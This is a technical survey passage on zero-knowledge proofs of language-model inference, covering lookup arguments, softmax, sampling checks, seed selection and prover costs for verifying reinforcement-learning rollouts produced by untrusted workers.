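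$$0 \le s + 2^{k-1} - 2^k c < 2^k$$

For example, let $s = 50$ and $k = 3$, working modulo 97. Then $s/2^k = 50/8 = 6.25$, which rounds to 6. This answer passes the check because $50 + 4 - 8 \cdot 6 = 6$ lies between 0 and 7. An answer of 7 fails because $50 + 4 - 8 \cdot 7 = -2 \equiv 95 \pmod{97}$, which is outside that range.

But the answer 31 also passes, because $8 \cdot 31 = 248$ and $54 - 248 = -194 = 0$. Every number in this field is divisible by 8, so each of the eight permitted remainders gives a value of $c$ that passes. Seven of these values are wrong: 18, 31, 43, 55, 67, 79 and 91. A second range check, on $c$ itself, removes them. If $c$ must be below 12, $8c$ can't reach 97, and only 6 is left.

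In Sable, each rounded number requires one committed value and two lookups, or three if the scaling might go in the other direction. A single table of $2^{26}$ rows holds the ranges for every width up to 24 bits and the function tables, so a wide range check takes no more work than a narrow one.

zkLLM merges rounding with the activation function that follows. In Sun and colleagues' example, a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) comes after a division by a scaling factor $\gamma$. One table for both steps would need an entry for every possible input. The prover instead splits the input into a quotient and a remainder and looks each up in its own table. With $2^{16}$ possible values for each, this takes 131,072 entries instead of about 4.3 billion. Jolt Atlas takes the idea further by cutting 64-bit lookups into short pieces, which saves memory but needs several passes over the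 data.

Rounding less often also saves lookups. A straightforward integer model rounds attention scores once after multiplying queries by keys and again after scaling the result. Qu and colleagues combine such neighbouring steps and round only at the end. This cut the time for lookups on GPT-2 from 22.4 to 12.1 seconds, and they show that it never increases the rounding error.

### Keeping numbers below the prime

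The false answer 31 passed because a number wrapped round the prime. This is hardly a concern in zkLLM, whose field has about $2^{254}$ elements, far more than the size of any number in the model. Sable's prime has only 31 bits, so Solberg has to bound every intermediate result.

The limit of $2^{29}$ on sums in the weight products holds when each sum has at most $2^{15}$ products of two 8-bit integers. Each integer is at most 127, so the total is at most about 528 million. The prime is about four times the limit. The longest dot product with the weights of Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 terms, fewer than $2^{15}$.

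The attention step has less headroom because it multiplies each value by a softmax weight of up to $2^{10}$, and a sum over 4,096 positions can approach $2^{29}$. For longer texts, Sable splits the sum into blocks of 4,096 positions, rounds each block's total and then adds the rounded totals.

Wrap-around also affects LogUp. In the example modulo 97, a prover that used the false pair 97 times would add $97 \cdot 11 = 0$ to the left-hand sum, as if the pair had never occurred. In general, $p$ copies of any value add up to zero in a field built on the prime $p$. This is also true in extension fields, so taking $Z$ from a larger one doesn't help.

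A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times $p$. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most $2^{30}$, each with its own counts, so that no chunk can contain $p$ copies of the same value. This takes 103 chunks for 4,096 tokens and 726 for 16,384.

### Normalisation

The normalisation in Qwen2.5-32B divides each number in a token's vector by the vector's root mean square. Sumcheck can prove the sum of squares. The square root and division need only one lookup per vector, because every number in it has the same divisor. The prover then multiplies each number by the result of that lookup and rounds each product, so most of the lookups in normalisation come from rounding.

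A table of every possible sum of squares would be too large, so Sable shifts the sum left or right by an even number of bits until it has 15 or 16 bits. It then looks up the reciprocal square root of the result and corrects for the shift. zkLLM similarly uses one lookup step to scale the sum down and another to find its reciprocal square root.

Solberg gives an example of how the shift could go wrong. Suppose the sum is 130,050. An honest prover shifts it right by two bits and looks up 32,512. A dishonest one could claim that the sum is tiny and shift it left by 14 bits:

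$$130{,}050 \cdot 2^{14} = p + 32{,}767$$

This wraps round to 32,767, which is in the table, and the normalised numbers come out about 255 times too large. Sable blocks the forgery with another range check, which allows a left shift only if the sum is below $2^{16}$. During Sable's development, a random search also found false values that passed one of the rounding checks, and Solberg added a further bound to exclude them.

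### Softmax in zkLLM

Softmax is harder to prove because each output depends on a whole row of scores. Qu and colleagues point out that even for a row of 32 scores of 16 bits each, a table of all possible rows would need $2^{512}$ entries. zkAttn, zkLLM's protocol for attention, splits softmax into parts that can be proved with ordinary lookup tables.

It starts by getting rid of the division. Subtracting the same number from every score in a row doesn't change the softmax. If $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the scores, leaving aside the scaling factors, the prover subtracts

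$$\hat{z} = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}$$

The exponentials of the shifted scores then add up to 1 and are the softmax outputs. For the scores 1, 2 and 3, $\hat{z}$ is about 3.41, so the shifted scores are about $-2.41$, $-1.41$ and $-0.41$, and their exponentials are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

The shifted scores are never positive, so the prover needs $e^{-x}$ only for $x \ge 0$. It writes $x$ in digits to some base $b$ and uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

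$$e^{-(x_0 + b x_1 + b^2 x_2 + \cdots)} = e^{-x_0} \cdot e^{-b x_1} \cdot e^{-b^2 x_2} \cdots$$

Each digit has its own table. In decimal, for example, $e^{-0.47} = e^{-0.4} \cdot e^{-0.07}$, so two tables of ten entries replace one of a hundred. Sun and colleagues used five 16-bit digits, which took 327,680 table entries in total instead of the $2^{80}$ that a single table would have needed.

The three lowest digits change the result so little that zkAttn sets their factors to 1 and checks only that the digits are valid. For the highest digits, a large enough value makes the exponential practically zero, so the table can return 0.

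The verifier checks that each row of the output adds up to 1, within a tolerance, and never checks the logarithm in $\hat{z}$. The tolerance is necessary because the prover rounds $\hat{z}$ to an integer and every table entry is rounded too. Sun and colleagues put the total error in the output at about 0.01, comparable to that of the 16-bit floating-point numbers that language models usually use.

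Several slightly different values of $\hat{z}$ can therefore pass, and each may give a different output. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a company ran the model it advertised. It matters more for rollouts, because a small change in the logits can change which token the seed selects, which would give the worker some influence over the output.

### Softmax with one right answer

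Sable subtracts the largest score in each row rather than a logarithm. The prover gives the position of this score and proves that it subtracted the score at that position. If any other score were larger, its exponential lookup would fail, because it would give a negative $x$, which the table does not contain.

For example, a row might have the scores 5, 9 and 7. If the prover subtracts each score from 7, the second score gives $x = 7 - 9 = -2$, which isn't in the table. If it subtracts each score from 10, all the lookups succeed, but 10 isn't one of the scores.

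The exponentials now add up to more than 1, so Sable has to divide by their sum. It looks up a reciprocal, multiplies and rounds. Solberg proves that every step has exactly one result that satisfies the checks. Each exponential also takes one lookup, while zkAttn needs one or more for every digit. But the exponential table has $2^{23}$ entries, about 8.4 million, and all heads and layers must use the same scaling to share it.

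### Why long texts cost more

Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has 40 units, called heads, that perform attention in parallel. Each token has a score for itself and every earlier token, so a text of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ scores per head. Doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the number of scores.

Sumcheck can prove the products of queries and keys without committing to the scores. The folding takes work in proportion to $S$. But the prover has to commit to the exponential of every score and look it up. With 64 layers of 40 heads, the numbers for Sable are as follows, including some padding:

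| Tokens in one text | Lookups for exponentials | All lookups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 22 billion | 108 billion | 21% |
| 16,384 | 346 billion | 720 billion | 48% |

In ordinary inference, attention would account for only about 14% of the multiplications at 16,384 tokens. If the other lookups keep growing in proportion to length, exponentials would make up about two thirds of all lookups at 32,768 tokens. Batching can't avoid this work, since it comes from the length of each text. In Solberg's measurements, one text of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four of 4,096.

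Sun and colleagues saw the same effect when they timed zkAttn on its own, using the first layer of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Proving time varied little with model size but a lot with text length.

Combining rounding steps helps more as texts get longer. For $h$ heads, $s$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, Qu and colleagues reduce the roundings in an attention layer from $\frac{3}{2}hs(s+1) + sd$ to $\frac{1}{2}hs(s+1) + sd$. For GPT-2, with 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, this removes 29% of the roundings at 32 tokens and 64% at 1,024. The number of roundings still grows with the square of the text's length.

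### Where the proving time goes

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give a breakdown by operation. Their system lets a developer prove how well a secret model does on texts that an auditor picks, which requires a proof of the forward pass. They measured four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100 GPU, with 512 tokens:

| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |
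| Matrix products within attention | 4.6–10.3 s |
| Matrix products with weights | 4.1–6.0 s |
| Activation functions | 3.0–5.0 s |
| Normalisation | 2.6–3.1 s |
| Total | 41–59 s |

Multiplying by the weights, which makes up most of ordinary inference, took at most 15% of the proving time. The totals are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, so they leave out any time needed to join the parts into one proof.

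Softmax takes a much smaller share in Sable, even with longer texts. In the main proving pass, softmax lookups took 119 of about 900 milliseconds per layer (13%) at 4,096 tokens, and about 30% of the time at 16,384 tokens. The design explains some of the difference. zkLLMPoT splits exponentials into digits, as zkAttn does, and works in a field of about 255 bits. It also processes the full square of attention scores, including scores between a token and later tokens, which Sable mostly skips. Model size also contributes, because Qwen2.5-32B is more than 20 times the size of the models in the table and its wider layers require more non-softmax work per attention score.

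## What must a proof cover to vouch for a whole rollout?

The methods described so far prove one forward pass over existing text. One pass is also enough for a rollout that the worker generated token by token, as long as the proof also shows that every token follows from the logits in that pass and that the text starts and ends where it should.

### One pass over the finished text

When a language model generates text, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the logits at position 10 are the same whether or not the text continues. A pass over the finished text therefore gives the same logits that the worker had when it picked each token, and in an integer model they match exactly.

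This turns generation into a list of separate checks. If each token of the answer follows from the prompt and the tokens before it, then the model would have generated this text token by token. The prover already knows every token, so it can do all the checks together.

For a prompt of $P$ tokens and an answer of $G$ tokens, Solberg's prover runs the model over $P + G - 1$ positions. It leaves out the last token because nothing comes after it. A 49-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer takes 2,048 positions. A prover that reran the sequence from the start for each new token would process 49 positions, then 50, and so on up to 2,048, for a total of about 2.1 million.

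Inference engines avoid this repetition by keeping the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, but a proof that followed the engine step by step would have to model that memory, which takes a lot of computation. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by certifying the finished sequence. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) does the same and reports a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT on a 512-token text from GPT-2. With a separate proof for each token, that text could need up to 512 proofs, so most of the speedup probably comes from making only one.

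### The 18-day estimate

A widely repeated estimate makes proofs for long texts seem to take far longer than this. Ong and colleagues estimated how long zkLLM would need for a 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B. They multiplied two timings from the zkLLM paper, 986 and 803 seconds, by 2,000 and got about 23 days to generate the proof and 18 days to validate it. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the estimate and corrected the labels, since the 986 seconds are for committing to the weights and the 803 seconds are for proving, but they kept the multiplication by 2,000.

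But the 803 seconds cover a whole text of 2,048 tokens, the sequence length Sun and colleagues used for all their main timings. That is just enough for the 49-token prompt and 2,000-token answer above, so proving this rollout's forward pass would take about 13 minutes, or 0.39 seconds per token, instead of 18 days. Solberg also takes the 803 seconds to cover 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) likewise gives a single time, 388.3 seconds, for zkLLM to prove "the entire inference process" of the 7-billion-parameter version. Checking the larger model's proof takes 3.95 seconds.

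The prover also makes the 986-second commitment once for each set of weights rather than for each token, so all the rollouts from one step of reinforcement learning could share it.

The estimate would be about right for a system that made a new full-length proof for every token, but it is about 2,000 times too high for zkLLM. Proving a whole rollout would take longer than the 13 minutes because, as Wang and colleagues point out, earlier systems proved only the transformer's computation and left out the rest of the generation process.

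### How the worker picked each token

The training update uses every token of a rollout, so the trainer needs a check on each one. If a proof covered only the last token of a 2,000-token rollout, the worker could generate the other 1,999 with a smaller model, and the proof would not detect it. FlashProve's default proof checks only a single token.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so this check only has to confirm that no other logit is higher. Rollouts need a positive temperature, which makes the choice random. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Sable uses inverse-CDF sampling, which lays the probabilities end to end and picks the token where a random number falls.

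Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, at temperature 1. Sable subtracts each logit from the highest one, takes the exponential of minus the difference, multiplies by 4,096 and rounds:

| Token | Logit | Integer $p$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 |
| B | 1 | 1,507 | 4,096 to 5,602 |
| C | 0 | 554 | 5,603 to 6,156 |

The three values add up to 6,157, so A has a probability of 66.5%, B of 24.5% and C of 9%. If the seed gives the random fraction 0.7 at this position, $0.7 \times 6{,}157$ rounds down to 4,309, which lies in B's range. To prove the choice, the worker uses range checks to show that $4{,}309 - 4{,}096 = 213$ and $5{,}602 - 4{,}309 = 1{,}293$ are both non-negative. If the worker claimed A, it would have to show that $4{,}095 - 4{,}309 = -214$ is non-negative, but in Sable's field $-214$ wraps round to about 2.1 billion, twice the largest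 value the range check accepts.

Solberg computes the random fraction for each position by hashing the seed together with the position and keeping 30 bits. Multiplying this fraction by the sum of the probabilities can give a 60-bit number, which is too large for a 31-bit field, so the proof does the multiplication in 10-bit pieces, as in long multiplication. This takes 18 range checks per generated token.

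Covering the vocabulary takes more work. Each of Qwen2.5-32B's 152,064 logits needs up to three lookups to round and one more to convert to a probability. This adds up to about 600,000 lookups per generated token, or about 2% more than the 26 million that a Sable proof already needs for each token. Sable's timed 4,096-token proof includes only 16 generated tokens, so its proving time reflects little of this extra work. Even for a rollout with thousands of generated tokens, though, the increase should be only a few percent.

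The worker has to sample with exactly this method. Karvonen and colleagues note that most inference engines instead use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to every logit and picks the highest total. The probabilities are the same, but a given seed leads to different tokens. Sable's rounding also sets $p = 0$ for any token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely token.

### Who picks the seed

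A proof of correct sampling gives little protection if the worker can try many seeds and choose which answer to submit. Suppose the policy solves a certain task a quarter of the time. A worker who correctly samples eight answers with eight different seeds has a 90% chance of getting at least one right answer to submit. If all 16 answers in a group were chosen this way, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that all of them were right, and the model would then learn nothing from the group. Otherwise, the trainer would greatly overestimate how well the policy does on the task.

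Song leaves this kind of selection outside FlashProve-Next's guarantees. That may be reasonable for a company selling model access, which pays for the full computation of each attempt and gains little from repeating it. A worker whose pay depended on right answers would have a much stronger motive to repeat attempts.

In Sable the seed depends on a nonce, a random number supplied by the customer. For a rollout, the trainer would supply it. One nonce is enough for a whole group of answers, because Sable can derive separate random numbers for each text in a batch. The worker could still generate an answer, dislike it and claim that its machine had crashed. Solberg suggests counting refusals, or sending the nonce only after the server has committed to answering. A trainer could also give the same task and nonce to another worker, who would produce the answer that the first one withheld, because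 the seed fixes the text.

### The end of the text

Sable's stopping rule requires that no token before the last be a stop token, and that the last either be a stop token or come at the maximum length. The verifier can check this directly because the text is public.

A worker that breaks off mid-answer fails the rule that an answer must end with a stop token or at the maximum length. If it inserts a stop token early, it passes that rule but fails the sampling check at that position, unless the seed selects the stop token there. The trainer must also set the maximum length, because a worker that could set it could pass off any beginning of an answer as complete.

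### Log-probabilities

The GRPO update also needs the probability with which the worker drew each token, which trainers usually store as a logarithm. A worker that reports false log-probabilities could make the trainer give some tokens too much weight and others too little, even if the text is correct.

Unless the trainer computes these numbers itself, as in INTELLECT-2, the proved statement must include them. Song leaves log-probabilities out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, and Sable's statement doesn't include them either. Adding them would be easy because a Sable proof already contains the values in the table above. For token B, the worker would reveal 1,507 and 6,157, and the trainer would divide the first by the second to get a probability of 0.245 and a log-probability of −1.41. The ratio is the exact probability with which the worker drew B, including any effect of rounding.

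### Prompts and tools

The proof must also cover the right prompt. A worker that knew the answer to a mathematics problem could insert it before the question, let the policy write a solution, and delete the answer before submitting the rollout. Solberg prevents this by having the verifier convert the prompt to tokens itself and reject any proof that covers additional text.

Agent rollouts are more complicated because they include text the policy didn't write. An agent writes a command, a tool such as a web search or a test program responds, and the agent continues with the response in its context. One pass can still cover the whole transcript, but the proof checks the sampling only for the tokens the policy wrote and takes the tool's tokens as given.

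Sable's current statement covers one prompt followed by one answer, so a worker would have to prove each turn separately, treating everything before it as the prompt. Proving ten turns of 1,000 tokens each this way would cover about 55,000 positions instead of 10,000. Wang and colleagues designed zkAgent to prove a multi-turn transcript in one pass. It took 99.74 seconds to produce the complete proof for a real coding-assistant task.

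The sampling check doesn't cover the tool's responses. Suppose the policy writes a faulty program and runs its tests, but the worker replaces the error message with "all tests passed", so the policy stops there. Every token the policy wrote would still pass the check.

zkAgent attaches a further proof to each response. If the response came from a website, a zkTLS proof shows that a particular server sent it over an encrypted connection. If it came from a program, a zkVM proof shows that the program gives this output for the stated input. *VET Your Agent* (2025) similarly lets an agent's owner combine different kinds of evidence, including trusted hardware and notarised records of encrypted connections.

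None of this guarantees that a tool's response is true. A zkTLS proof authenticates a web page even if the page is wrong, and a worker that controls the website can put anything on it. When a tool's output depends on the time of day or the contents of a shared database, the trainer may be unable to reproduce it. Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from the scope of FlashProve-Next in all these cases. For many mathematics and coding tasks, the trainer can avoid the problem by running the tests itself, which it would often do anyway to compute the reward.

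### Why the worker has to run the integer model

All of these checks assume that the logits have one correct value, but on a GPU they vary slightly with the order of the additions. Language models commonly use BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The number 256 fits, and so does 258, but 257 needs nine digits and gets rounded to 256. Therefore

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

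GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the differences are smaller than this, but they don't disappear.

The order of addition depends on many things that the worker may not notice. Karvonen and colleagues explain that an inference engine chooses among kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, according to how many texts it is processing at that moment. The order also varies with the GPU model and software version. Ong and colleagues note that splitting a matrix over several GPUs changes the result, and that errors build up in the stored keys and values as a text gets longer. Some mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, also limit how many tokens each sub-network accepts, so somebody else's text can change which sub-network a token goes to.

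A tiny numerical error can change which token is selected. In the example with three tokens, A's probability is 0.6652, so the random fraction 0.665 selects A. If a different order of additions lowered A's logit by 0.004, its probability would fall to 0.6643 and the same fraction would select B. Every later token would then be computed from different preceding text, so the two versions can diverge completely.

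Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when they recomputed texts with the same seed. At a 98% match rate, a 2,000-token rollout would have about 40 mismatches, so a check that required an exact match would reject almost every honest worker.

Special kernels can make floating-point inference repeatable on one type of GPU with one version of the software, but proving it would still take a great deal of computation. An integer model sums a whole dot product exactly and rounds once at the end, so sumcheck can handle the additions. Floating-point arithmetic may round after every addition, and the proof would have to check each rounding. For Qwen2.5-32B, that could require something like 32 billion lookups per token instead of 26 million.

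The worker therefore has to generate the rollout with the integer model. If it generated the text with an ordinary engine and tried to prove it afterwards, the proof would fail at the first position where the two models produced different tokens. Solberg wrote a separate inference engine to run the integer model. When generating 32 texts at a time, it decodes at 79% of the speed of a standard engine using 8-bit floating-point numbers. It is 2.7 times slower at processing prompts, which matters less for rollouts with a short prompt and a long answer.

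Honest workers also face a small risk that no valid proof exists for their rollout, because some inputs could push a number in the integer model outside its permitted range. Solberg looked for such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 adversarial sequences, and found none. The search didn't include any generated tokens, so a trainer should have some rule for rollouts that an honest worker cannot prove.

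### Tolerating small differences

FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point engine. The engine records its intermediate values, and the proof recomputes randomly chosen pieces of the computation from the recorded inputs. Each result only has to match the recorded value to within the rounding error that its operation can cause. Errors can't build up from layer to layer, because every check starts from the values the engine used. Song tested 1.85 million blocks of matrix products from honest runs and found no false rejections.

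The random checks are a weak safeguard for rollouts because, with the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song argues that a company gains little from this, since it would have to keep two models in memory. But someone who wants to influence training could do so to a great extent by changing half the tokens in every rollout. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which multiplies the proving work by 6.6, and a worker could still alter 200 tokens in a 2,000-token answer.

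### Training on integer rollouts

If the worker runs an integer model and the trainer computes gradients in BF16, the rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the BF16 model at only 86% of positions, though it does almost as well as the BF16 model on school mathematics problems.

Suppose the integer model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the BF16 model gives it 0.27. The trainer should multiply this token's contribution by $0.27/0.30 = 0.9$, because the worker draws it more often than the policy would. A trainer that computes both probabilities in BF16 gets a ratio of 1 at the first update, so it doesn't correct for the difference. With proved log-probabilities from the integer model, it can use the correct ratio.

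Even then the correction is incomplete, because the token's context also came from the integer model. Correcting for that would mean multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens. If each ratio were 1.01, the product over 2,000 tokens would be over 400 million, and a few rollouts would outweigh all the others. GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, which avoids this problem but leaves some bias.

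The trainer can't easily switch to the integer model for its gradients. Rounding makes the model's output a step function of its weights, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere.

It isn't clear how much the mismatch would harm training. In tests before INTELLECT-2, rewards rose just as well with weights up to four steps old, which suggests that reinforcement learning can work despite some difference between the two policies. But that difference came from recent training, while rounding introduces a different kind of error that recurs at every step. Solberg measured the integer model on text prediction and standard benchmarks but did not train on its output.

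The trainer would also have to make a new integer model after every update. Solberg's conversion program quantizes the weights and runs a short text through the model to choose its scaling constants. For Qwen2.5-32B, this takes less than four minutes on one GPU, most of it spent loading and saving files. The trainer has to publish the constants and lookup tables along with the weights, because a worker that supplied its own tables could change what the model computes. The conversion uses floating-point arithmetic and can occasionally round a weight differently on another machine, so workers should download the integer model rather than convert the weights themselves. Its 8-bit weights would take up about half of INTELLECT-2's 62 GB.

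A more precise integer model would reduce the mismatch. Solberg found that storing queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap to BF16 in text prediction. Scores would then be too large for the exponential table, so the proof would have to round each one before looking it up. Under Solberg's cost model, proofs would then take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384.

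## What did the first provers for language models cost?

Between 2024 and mid-2026, researchers built provers for language models in two main ways. Some wrote circuit compilers, which translate a neural network into constraints for a general-purpose proof system. Others designed protocols specifically for transformers, usually with sumcheck for the matrix products. A compiler saves design work, but Benno and colleagues cite an overhead of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the original computation for general-purpose proof systems. The published timings cover different amounts of work, from a single matrix product to a full pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

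### Compiling a network for Halo2

Two of the early compilers, ezkl and ZKML, produce circuits for Halo2, a proof system from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Halo2 lays out a computation in a grid. A compiler could write the dot product $2 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 7$ as two rows:

| Input | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 31 |

One constraint requires the running total in every row to equal the previous total plus the input times the weight. Other constraints require certain cells to hold the same number, such as the cell containing 31 here and the cell where the next layer uses it. Lookup tables go in extra columns. The prover turns each column into a polynomial, commits to it and shows that the constraints hold in every row. The same network can fit into the grid in many ways, and ZKML searches for the layout with the lowest estimated proving time.

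Halo2's grid works for almost any computation, but it handles matrix products badly because every multiplication takes up cells. Sumcheck avoids this by proving a whole product from folded matrices. Benno and colleagues add that Halo2's lookup tables must also fit in the grid, which limits ezkl to tables for small ranges of numbers.

*NanoZK* estimates that a single circuit for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, would have more than a billion constraints. The number of rows in the circuit's grid must be a power of two, so a circuit slightly too big for one grid needs another twice as long. Proving time grows a little faster than the number of rows, and the prover must also keep very large columns in memory.

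The same paper gives timings for ezkl on the feed-forward part of one transformer layer, which is two matrix products with a non-linear function between them. At model widths (the number of values representing each token) of 64, 128 and 256, proving took 89, 412 and 1,847 seconds. Each doubling of the width quadrupled the number of weights and made proving take about 4.5 times as long. This growth rate is probably more reliable than the times, since the paper also reports 19.3 seconds for width 64 on a slower machine. At a width of 512, ezkl ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB. GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 layers.

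The developers of ezkl also published a benchmark for a complete model, a toy called nanoGPT with about 250,000 parameters. Benno and colleagues report that the proof took 237 seconds and verification took 0.34 seconds. Before proving, ezkl spent 404 seconds generating keys, the data about a circuit that the prover and verifier need.

ZKML could handle GPT-2, which has 500 times as many parameters. Qu and colleagues list a proving time of 4,026 seconds on 32 CPU threads. The proof was only 7.8 kB but took 12.1 seconds to verify. When Sun and colleagues tested an earlier compiler from the group behind ZKML, it ran out of memory on models with more than 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated its times for larger models, so the roughly 50-fold speedup they report for zkLLM rests partly on estimates.

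### Splitting the circuit into pieces

A prover can avoid one very large circuit by proving the model in pieces. NanoZK still uses Halo2 but makes separate proofs for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. The prover publishes a commitment to the numbers that pass from one piece to the next, and the proofs on both sides refer to it, so a cheater can't change the numbers in between. Memory use then depends on the largest piece, and several machines can work on the same text at once. On a single CPU, parallel proving was only 2.66 times as fast as sequential proving because the proofs competed for the processor's cache.

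NanoZK's measurements were all at widths much smaller than GPT-2's. The widest complete layer it proved had a width of 128 and took 94 seconds. Attention alone took 184 seconds at width 256. For GPT-2, the paper projects 68 seconds per layer, or about 14 minutes for all 12, assuming a GPU 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU.

The paper's projection of 25 seconds looks too optimistic. The paper assumes that the proving time for attention grows with the square of the width, so increasing the width from 256 to 768 would raise the time from 184 seconds to about 1,660. Even a 30-fold speedup would only reduce that to 55 seconds. In the paper's own tests of the main elliptic-curve operation, an RTX 3090 was at most 8.1 times as fast as one CPU thread and at most about twice as fast as 32 threads.

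The feed-forward timings are also puzzling. Proving took about 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768. According to the paper, the grid always has 131,072 rows, and smaller models leave some of them unused. But at width 768 the feed-forward part has 4.7 million weights, or about 36 per row, and the appendix describes a constraint for each multiplication, so it isn't clear how all the constraints fit. The paper's comparison with other provers lists 43 seconds for the feed-forward part of one layer alongside times for whole models.

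Verification would also be slow. For GPT-2, the paper projects about six minutes if the verifier checks the pieces one after another, while rerunning GPT-2 on a short text would take less than a second.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, cut the computation into much smaller pieces. The system proves each operation in short segments, then merges the proofs recursively until only one is left. This is possible because checking a proof is a small computation, so a prover can make a new proof that it has checked two others. Each proof is 32 to 36 kB and takes about a third of a second to verify, however much computation it covers.

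Wang converted the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 into an integer model called ZK-DeepSeek and timed proofs of eight of its components on a 24-token input. Proving one component, multiplication by a $7{,}168 \times 512$ weight matrix, took 204,138 seconds (more than two days) on a desktop computer. About 195,000 seconds of that went to proofs about the weight matrix, which has 3.7 million entries. Wang gives no proving time for the full model, but at that rate, the proofs for all 671 billion parameters would take more than 1,100 years.

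Wang expects a GPU version to be faster by several orders of magnitude. The proofs about the weights can be reused, but in reinforcement learning only until the next weight update. Reuse may also be unsafe. The system checks a matrix product by combining the entries of each matrix with powers of a random number $z$, and the proofs about the weights contain results for one particular $z$. A prover that reused them would know $z$ before choosing its output, so it could pick a false output with the same combined value as the correct one.

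ZKTorch, a compiler from 2025, combines its proofs by accumulation. The prover merges two claims of the same form into one, using a random multiplier so that errors are very unlikely to cancel out, and does the computationally heavy final check only once. Its reported proving time for Llama 2 7B is 2,646 seconds per token. Taken literally, that would mean 61 days for a 2,000-token answer, but this estimate may repeat the mistake behind the 18-day estimate for zkLLM.

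### Lookups on whole operations

Jolt Atlas, by Benno and colleagues, also works as a compiler but doesn't use Halo2. Like ezkl, it reads models in ONNX, a file format that most machine-learning software can export to. An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of operations on whole arrays of numbers, such as a matrix product or a softmax. Jolt Atlas proves these operations with sumcheck and uses lookups for the non-linear ones. It grew out of Jolt, a prover for ordinary programs that checks each processor instruction with a lookup. Because Jolt Atlas proves array operations directly, it doesn't have to prove what a processor would do with its registers to carry them out.

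Benno and colleagues ran their benchmarks on a MacBook with 16 GB of memory. The proof for nanoGPT took 14 seconds, about a seventeenth of ezkl's published time. For GPT-2, the whole process took about 38 seconds, including 16 for sumcheck, 13.5 for commitments and their openings, and 7.5 for recording the computation. GPT-2 has 500 times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took less than three times as long, so the number of parameters can't determine most of the time. The length of the text may matter more, but Benno and colleagues don't give it for either model.

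Jolt Atlas also changes the model to keep its lookup tables small. It divides the inputs to functions such as tanh by a constant, typically 4, and doesn't correct for this afterwards. This can change the output substantially by moving an input out of the region where the function is nearly flat. For example, tanh(3) is 0.995, while tanh(0.75) is 0.635. Benno and colleagues argue that the change makes little difference because most inputs lie in the flat regions. They report output differences of up to 55 on a scale of 128 and consider this acceptable for most tasks. For rollouts it would be a serious problem, because the worker would be proving text from a model noticeably different from the policy.

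### Protocols designed for transformers

Sun and colleagues had already avoided large circuits in 2024 by building zkLLM on sumcheck and lookups. Its proof for Llama 2 13B took 803 seconds and 23.1 GB of memory to produce on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Converting the model to integers raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528.

Proving time grew much more slowly than model size. Sun and colleagues also timed proofs for OPT, a family of open models from Meta. OPT-13B has 104 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, but its proof took only 9.6 times as long (713 seconds versus 73.9 seconds). The larger model computes about 11 times as many attention scores, which is consistent with softmax taking up much of the proving time.

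The time to commit to the weights grew in proportion to model size, from 11.8 seconds for OPT-125M to 1,270 seconds for OPT-13B. In reinforcement learning, every update would require a new commitment. For a 32-billion-parameter model like the one in INTELLECT-2, each commitment would take about 40 minutes on one A100, whereas the trainer needed 14 minutes to send out new weights. The trainer could divide the work among many GPUs, or skip the commitment by evaluating the weight polynomials itself.

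Sun and colleagues say their zkLLM proof covers the entire inference process, but Gailly and colleagues say it covers only specific components, such as softmax. Either way, the proof does not cover how tokens are chosen.

Qu and colleagues designed zkGPT to run on ordinary processors. It proves GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds with 32 CPU threads, while a version without their optimisations took 52.3 seconds on 32 threads and 319.6 seconds on one. Part of the gain comes from combining rounding steps, and part from a technique called circuit squeeze. GKR normally works back through a circuit one layer at a time, and its threads have to wait for one another at each layer. In zkGPT, the prover has already committed to every rounded result, so the checks on different parts of the model are independent and can run in parallel. This cut the time for the layer-by-layer sumchecks from 20.3 seconds to 5.7.

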